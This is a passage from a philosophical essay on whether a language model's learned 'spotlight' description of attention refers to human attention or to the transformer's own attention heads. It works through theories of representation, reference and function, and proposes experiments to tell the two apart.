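- **What people report about their attention.** The man reports that he is attending to the woman.
- **The succession of topics in a text.** The sentence moves from the man's remark to the tiles.
- **The transformer's routing**, meaning what its attention heads select. At the last word, some heads may attend to "tiles", others to "her" and others to the first token.

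Human attention, reports of it and the topics of a text usually match, because people mostly write about what they are attending to and mostly describe it honestly. The transformer's routing overlaps with the topics too, since its heads tend to give more weight to the words that matter in a text. This makes it hard to tell which of these the description is about. Sentences like the one about the tiles are useful because the candidates differ in them.

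### Resemblance of structure

Perhaps a model is about whatever shares its structure. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between its own parts or states and some domain to accomplish a task. Language models seem to contain such correspondences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models some colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. GPT-3 could then produce good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples, which suggests that its representations of these words are arranged much like the colours themselves.

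Correspondences are too easy to find to settle which system a description is a model of. Suppose the spotlight description depicts a focus that moves from the first paragraph of a text to the second and then the third. This path matches both a reader's attention and the order of the topics. If each of GPT-3's 9,216 heads favoured one of the three paragraphs at random at each of three steps, one head in 27, or about 341 heads, would follow the same path by chance. Real heads don't attend at random, but with so many of them, finding some that match the description would be very weak evidence that it is a model of GPT-3.

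Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, argues more generally that a structure can match many things without being about any of them. Before anyone can say that a map has the same structure as Chicago, they have to choose which marks on the paper count as objects and which relations between them matter, and there are indefinitely many ways to choose. Sutter and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks with their proof about flexible mappings.

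Resemblance also works in both directions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1968 that if a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait, but the duke isn't a picture of the portrait. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that matching structure can help determine what a representation is about only when combined with causes and history.

### Causes and information

The simplest causal theory, in which a mental state represents whatever always causes it, can't explain how a state could misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows this with the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. The fox has caused the state that cats usually cause, so the theory implies that the state means "a cat or a small fox" and that Joan hasn't made a mistake. Under this theory, a schema couldn't be inaccurate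 either.

The simplest theory also counts too many states as models of the transformer's routing. Attention heads help cause nearly every state in the later layers of a transformer, including its representation of Paris, but that representation isn't about attention heads.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, many philosophers add that a state represents something only if the system uses it because of the information it carries. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses an example from neuroscience to show why this matters. Researchers had widely assumed that a signal in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the brain's cortex, was important for behaviour, but behaviour didn't change when Katz and colleagues knocked the signal out with a drug. By the same reasoning, a direction in the residual stream could vary with the attention heads without representing them, if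 nothing later in the network used it.

Human attention has a much less direct connection to a language model, but an indirect connection may be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. Training on human writing connects a language model to the things people write about in a similar way. Its states could therefore carry information about human attention, just as they do about uranium.

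On the causal account, the spotlight description could be a model of either human attention or the transformer's routing. It could be a model of human attention because human attention shaped the text the transformer learned from, and the transformer uses patterns in that text to make predictions. It would be a model of the transformer's routing only if some state tracked what the attention heads selected and the transformer used that state.

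### Function

Accounts based on function make it easier to explain how a representation can be wrong. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. The philosopher Karen Neander defined the function of an organism's part as the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that type, because it helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Other philosophers allow learning to create functions as well. On these accounts, a representation is about whatever it has the function of matching or responding to, and it is wrong when it fails to do so.

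It can be hard to say what that function is. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan distinguishes the system that produces a representation, here the frog's visual system, from the system that consumes it, here the one that catches prey. The prey-catching system can feed the frog in its normal way only if food is present when the representation occurs, so on her theory the representation means that food is there. Neander put more weight on what the visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving.

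*Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning about consumers to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses would help them survive a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, and this determines what each call means.

In a language model, the consumers of an internal state are later layers, which use it to predict the next token. Suppose one state depicts the man in the novel as attending to the tiles, and later layers use it to predict that he will miss the woman's question. For the prediction to succeed in the normal way, the state has to match the man's attention, but not the attention heads. Neander focuses instead on the producers, here the earlier layers, which respond to clues in the text such as the word "counting". Neither approach makes the description about the transformer's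 routing, though they may differ on whether it is about the man's attention or only the text.

Shea gives learning a larger role. In his theory, a system's task functions are outcomes that it produces reliably in varied conditions and that a process such as learning with feedback has stabilised. A representation is about the conditions that help explain how the system achieved those outcomes. Shea thinks new representations are therefore often about the things that caused them to develop. For example, when someone learns to recognise a new person, the new brain state refers to the person whose face they saw.

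The spotlight description developed in response to writing by and about people, so this also suggests it is about human attention. But Shea thinks a system can also represent things inside itself. When an animal learns from rewards, its brain compares the reward it expected with the one it received and uses the difference to update its expectations. He thinks this calculation involves representing the content of another representation. A language model could in principle represent its own attention, if doing so helped it perform a task that learning had stabilised.

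### One description with several uses

Cummins separates the content of a representation from its target. The content is what would make the representation accurate, and the target is what a particular use of it is supposed to represent. A chess program might have a variable for the current position. The program treats whatever board is stored there as the current position, so the current position is the target even if the stored board shows a different one. Cummins calls a mechanism that sets a target in this way an intender. An error is a mismatch between content and target.

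A representation therefore has a target only in a particular use. The chess program can use the same board representation for the current position at one time and for the position after three moves at another. The target of the spotlight description could likewise vary. When a language model predicts the next line of the novel, the target would be the man's attention. When a user asks which paragraph the model was focusing on, the target could be the transformer's own attention, which the description would then represent poorly.

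To model its own attention, the network would need a mechanism whose job is to represent that attention, something like the chess program's variable. The word "you" in the user's question isn't enough, and it may refer to a character the network portrays rather than to the network itself. If the mechanism that answers the question has the job of working out what a helpful person would say, the answer models a human report.

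Millikan objects that Cummins separates content too much from the way a system reads its representations. On his view, she argues, a system could apply a representation correctly and then break down because it couldn't use a representation of that kind. An attention schema has to help control attention, so a state that correctly represented a transformer's attention would be useless as a schema if it did so in a form that no other part of the network could read.

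### Why a caricature is a caricature of someone

Graziano calls awareness a caricature of attention. A caricature's subject is whatever it refers to, which may not be what it most resembles. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, who developed Goodman's work, discusses a caricature that represents Winston Churchill as a bulldog. The drawing may look more like a bulldog than like Churchill, but it is a caricature of Churchill because it refers to him. "Bulldog" describes only what kind of picture it is.

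This distinction between representing something and representing it *as* something else fits the spotlight description well. If the description refers to a transformer, it represents the transformer as having human attention, just as the drawing represents Churchill as a bulldog, however inaccurate the description is. But under this theory, its inaccuracies can't be excused as distortions of a transformer unless it already refers to one.

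A caption or the artist's intention can determine what a newspaper cartoon refers to. The brain's arm schema is connected to a particular arm, because signals from that arm update the schema and the brain uses it when moving that arm. When a transformer first learns the spotlight description from text, the description has no such connections to the transformer. The other possible source of reference is language itself.

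### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. But suppose a student called Luke reads this sentence in an article and repeats it in a text message. He says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

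If reference works this way, a language model might refer to Peano too. People used the words in its training text to talk about particular things, so the text is more than a set of marks. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant language community, and that belonging doesn't require it to have seen or touched anything. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

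Luke's mistake closely resembles one a language model might make about itself. Luke's beliefs are true of Gödel, but his words refer to Peano. Similarly, the spotlight description may be roughly true of people, but a model's words "my attention" could still refer to the transformer's attention, which the spotlight describes badly.

The word "attention" complicates this. Mandelkern and Linzen use Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ because that is the liquid they have always used it for. If "attention" works the same way, the everyday word refers to a process in people, and what a transformer does might not be attention, just as XYZ is not water. But engineers have called the transformer's operation "attention" since 2017, and language models learn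 the word from engineers' papers as well as from novels.

A language model may therefore belong to two communities that use the word "attention" differently. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model could belong to many communities and that this might make it indeterminate what its words refer to, though they think the same is true of people to a lesser extent. Context could sometimes help determine which use applies. "My attention heads" is clearly connected to the engineers' use, while "you have my full attention" is much closer to everyday speech.

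Some philosophers also require the speaker to have a certain intention. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes Saul Kripke's view that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. It is hard to say whether a language model has such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the more demanding view that a word refers to something only if the speaker intends it to refer to whatever fits her beliefs. Luke intends to refer to whoever proved the result, which would be Gödel, but he still refers to Peano. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that any reference a language model has derives from what people have done with language in the world. This fits everyday talk of attention particularly well, because almost all of that talk has been about people.

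A description would not be a schema just because it referred to the transformer. A language model's statement about "my attention" could refer to its attention heads even if it were based only on written sources, just as a physiologist can describe the blood flow in her own head from what she has studied.

### The argument from training

The way language models learn gives a fairly strong reason to think that the spotlight description is about people. The argument goes like this:

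1. A learned representation is about whatever it had to match in order to be useful during training.
2. The spotlight description was useful because it helped the model predict human writing.
3. It helped when it matched the attention of the people who wrote the text or appeared in it, whatever the attention heads were doing.
4. Therefore, it is about human attention.

The training error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

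$$L = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token that actually came next. The errors for individual tokens add up, so the error for a longer continuation is the negative logarithm of its probability.

Suppose the novel continues with "He missed her question." A model that represents the man as attending to the tiles might give this continuation a probability of 0.06, for an error of about 2.8. A model that treats his report as accurate might give it only 0.01, for an error of about 4.6. Training would therefore favour the model that tracks the man's attention. It would not favour a description for matching the transformer's own heads.

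Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, makes a similar argument about consciousness. Her "error theory" of chatbots' claims to have feelings is that they have learned from so much human data that their concepts resemble ours, so they talk about minds as we do. The same explanation works for spotlight talk. But showing where a description came from doesn't settle what it is about now. Luke also got his sentence from someone else, but if he later met Peano, he could use the name to keep track of the man in front of him.

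The argument may also overstate what predicting text can achieve. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token correctly. They doubt that this is enough to make a state represent something in the world, because the model's success depends only on text. If they are right, a model trained only to predict text might have a description of how topics follow each other in texts, and human attention would only be part of the explanation for those texts.

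They think later training with human feedback can supply what is missing. People rank a model's answers by norms that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. On this view, one of the language model's functions is then to say what is true. If it gives the wrong date for a battle, it has misrepresented the world, not just produced an unlikely word. It doesn't have to be right most of the time to have this function. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

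This helps less with statements about the transformer's attention. The people ranking answers can look up the date of a battle, but they usually can't see which paragraph the attention heads used. If "I focused on your second paragraph" earns the same reward whether or not it is true, training can't favour it for being true. Feedback in these cases equally supports two functions. One is being truthful in general, which would extend to statements that nobody checks. The other is saying what people find believable, and people find the spotlight description very believable.

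### Whether the transformer can take over the description

The argument from training assumes that a description keeps the target it had when the model learned it. But functions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which descend from wings but no longer have the function of flying. Some philosophers therefore define functions by recent selection. If a language model came to use the spotlight description to monitor its own attention, as Graziano's imaginary machine does with its eel, the description's origin in human writing might no longer determine its target.

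Brains extend existing models to new things. In 1996, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained monkeys to pull food towards them with a rake. They recorded from neurons that responded both to touches on the hand and to things the monkey saw near that hand. After the monkey had used the rake for a few minutes, some of these neurons also responded to things near the rake. This didn't happen when the monkey only held the rake. In 2009, Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues found a related effect in humans. After using a long mechanical grabber, people judged touches on the elbow and fingertip to be further apart than before, as if their arm had grown.

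The rubber-hand illusion works even with a useless object. In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's hand behind a screen, put a rubber hand in view and stroked both with paintbrushes at the same time. Many participants felt the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and some said it felt like their own. The illusion was much weaker when the strokes were out of sync. Manos Tsakiris and Patrick Haggard later found that the felt position of the real hand shifted towards a rubber hand in a plausible posture, but not towards a wooden stick or a rubber hand at an impossible angle.

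The brain already has a working body schema, which touch, vision and movement constantly update. These experiments suggest that a new object becomes part of the schema when signals from the object fit closely enough with those updates. The monkey moves the rake and sees at once where it goes, and the participant sees a brushstroke at the moment of feeling one. Resemblance helps, since a stick didn't work as well as a rubber hand, but the rake shows that an object the animal can control doesn't have to look like a body part.

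In these experiments, a schema of one's own body extends to a foreign object. A language model would have to make a harder transition, turning the spotlight description, which is of other people, into a schema of itself. Humans may do something similar. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know many of their own thoughts by applying to themselves the ability they use to interpret others. But they can apply this ability to their own inner speech, images and behaviour as these occur. A language model would also need an ongoing source of information about its own attention, and something that made it correct the description when it was wrong.

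Ordinary training on human text provides no such correction. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might come closer. The model writes out its reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Suppose a model has to find a date in ten documents and sometimes writes "I should focus on document 2" before answering. Its attention heads then process this sentence and may attend more to document 2, much as Zhang and colleagues' models did when a user named a document. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time after writing the sentence and 60 per cent otherwise, training will tend to make the sentence more common in similar situations.

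The sentence would then have acquired a new function. As with the monkeys' alarm calls, we can look at how the consumer responds. Here the consumer is the model's later processing, which takes the sentence as input and attends to document 2. The sentence would be useful because it affects the transformer's attention, whether or not it matched anything a person was attending to. This is the closest equivalent to the monkey's rake, because the model acts, receives the result and changes what it does.

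This would still fall short of an attention schema. "The answer is probably in document 2" might improve the model's answers just as much without mentioning attention. If the two sentences earn the same reward, it is hard to argue that the reward has made one of them about the attention heads. An instruction can also move attention without tracking it. Bob's arm schema has to update even when someone else moves his arm, and a "focus" state would similarly have to change when something other than the model's own instruction redirected its heads.

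A prompt might create a weaker, temporary connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that examples in a prompt can give a model a function that lasts only as long as the task, such as matching colour words to the right codes. A researcher could give a model examples of paragraphs paired with correct reports of which ones its attention heads had used, then ask it for another report. The examples would make the model's own attention the standard for a correct report, though the model might lack the internal information it needs to meet that standard.

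Training a model directly on correct reports about its attention heads would go further, because its training error would then depend on whether it had described its own attention correctly. In Shea's theory, this training could stabilise a new task function and change what the description represents. The human spotlight model could therefore, in principle, become a model of the transformer's own attention, but the evidence for this would have to come from what later training did to the network.

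### Whether there is a single right answer

The target may also be indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen would harm them, so the magnets' function seems to be to indicate where there is none. But they do this by indicating magnetic north, so that could equally be their function. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up to their death, the magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen is but correctly represented the local magnetic field.

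A language model detects human attention through text, much as some bacteria detect low oxygen through magnetism. Its spotlight description could represent people's attention or the patterns in writing that usually accompany it. The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that a state is about the more distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. Language models can learn to recognise distraction from a wandering gaze, a missed question or an unfinished sentence, and no fixed list of clues seems to cover every case. This favours the view that the description represents human attention rather than any particular pattern in the text, although philosophers dispute whether Dretske's suggestion works.

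The accounts give these verdicts on the text-learned spotlight description:

| Account | Most likely target | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance of structure | Human attention fits best, but many other things fit too | Which correspondences count |
| Causes and information | Human attention or topics | Whether some state also tracks the heads and the network uses it |
| Function for the consumer | Human attention, as far as it helps prediction | What later layers use the description for |
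| Function of the producer | Human attention or clues to it in the text | What earlier layers learned to respond to |
| Function from learning | Human attention at first, possibly the transformer's routing later | What later training rewarded |
| Cummins's targets | Different for different uses | Whether the network has a mechanism for representing its own attention |
| Representing one thing as another | Whatever the description refers to | What gives it that reference |
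| History of the words | Human attention for everyday phrases, possibly the transformer's for "my attention" | Which language community the model belongs to |

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Graziano compares rival theories of consciousness to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. He thinks attention, the global workspace and the integration of information are aspects of one process in the brain, and that a single model could depict them all, as a photograph of an elephant shows its trunk, body and tail. Human attention, people's reports of it and the topics they write about could likewise be parts of one larger target, because each helps to explain the others.

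The transformer's routing happens in a different system from human attention and can change while human attention stays the same. To separate the two, researchers could give a model the scene with the tiles and then ask what the woman said, so that its heads had to draw on her words while the man's attention remained on the tiles. A state that still indicated the tiles would be tracking the man's attention, while one that shifted to her words might be tracking the transformer's own. Because that shift might also reflect the topic of the question, researchers would still have to redirect the heads without changing the text.
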